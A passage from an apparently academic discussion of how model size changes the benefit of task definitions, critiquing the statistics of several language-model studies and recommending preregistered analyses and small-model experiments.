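where P is the number of parameters and c is 1 with the definition and 0 without it. β₁ describes how accuracy without a definition changes with size, β₂ is the definition benefit for a model of average size (when log P is measured from its average), and β₃ is the size interaction. For the two T5 models on classification tasks, β₃ would be about 0.2 per doubling of size.

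*INCLUDE-2.0* lets accuracy rise with size at a different rate in each family but uses the same β₃ for all of them. A study of definitions should let β₃ vary by family too, since earlier comparisons found that the benefit grew with size in some families and shrank in others. It should also let the benefit of definitions vary by task. Ignoring these differences would make β₃ look more certain than it is. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), which tests what models infer about invented things from connecting words, includes a similar interaction but measures size in billions of parameters instead of taking the logarithm. Going from 1B to 2B then counts as much as going from 31B to 32B, which doesn't seem to match how scores usually grow.

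Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, come close to testing whether model size changes the effect of a written description. They told models to play a character and measured how much this harmed performance on ordinary instructions. They used a small and a large model from each of three families, plus Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a third size category. On general instructions, the harm shrank by 8.9 points with each step up in size category (95% interval 7.9 to 9.9).

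That interval is probably too narrow for a claim about model size in general. The regression treats each combination of character and family as a separate group, although the eight characters in a family share the same models. If each family counts once, three families would all show effects in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, and six would do so about 3% of the time. Comparing only small and large models within a family also leaves the shape of the curve unknown.

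When each model counts as one observation, a single unusual model can decide the result. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether 12 models were more likely to adopt a wrong answer when it came from models of their own family. The effect was not significant with all 12 (p = 0.086) but was significant without Llama-3.2-3B (p = 0.002), which adopted wrong answers far more often than the others even when given no information about their source. Researchers should therefore decide which models to include, and when to exclude one, before they see the results. For task definitions, they should also specify in advance which part of the definition they will delete, which scale they will use and which sign they expect β₃ to have.

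Small models could make some of this feasible. The *PolyPythias* runs provide ten pretrained models at each of five sizes, which researchers could tune with and without definitions to estimate τ. But models this small may do too poorly on many of the tasks to show any benefit, and the results might not carry over to larger ones. Lourie and colleagues could predict the pretraining loss of larger models from models of 4M to 34M parameters, but they had to try 256 combinations of settings per size to do so accurately. With 4 combinations, they saw no trend. They also warn that small errors grow when researchers extrapolate, and cite earlier work in which only 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. They recommend using small experiments mainly to learn how a model's behavior changes with size, rather than to predict exact scores.
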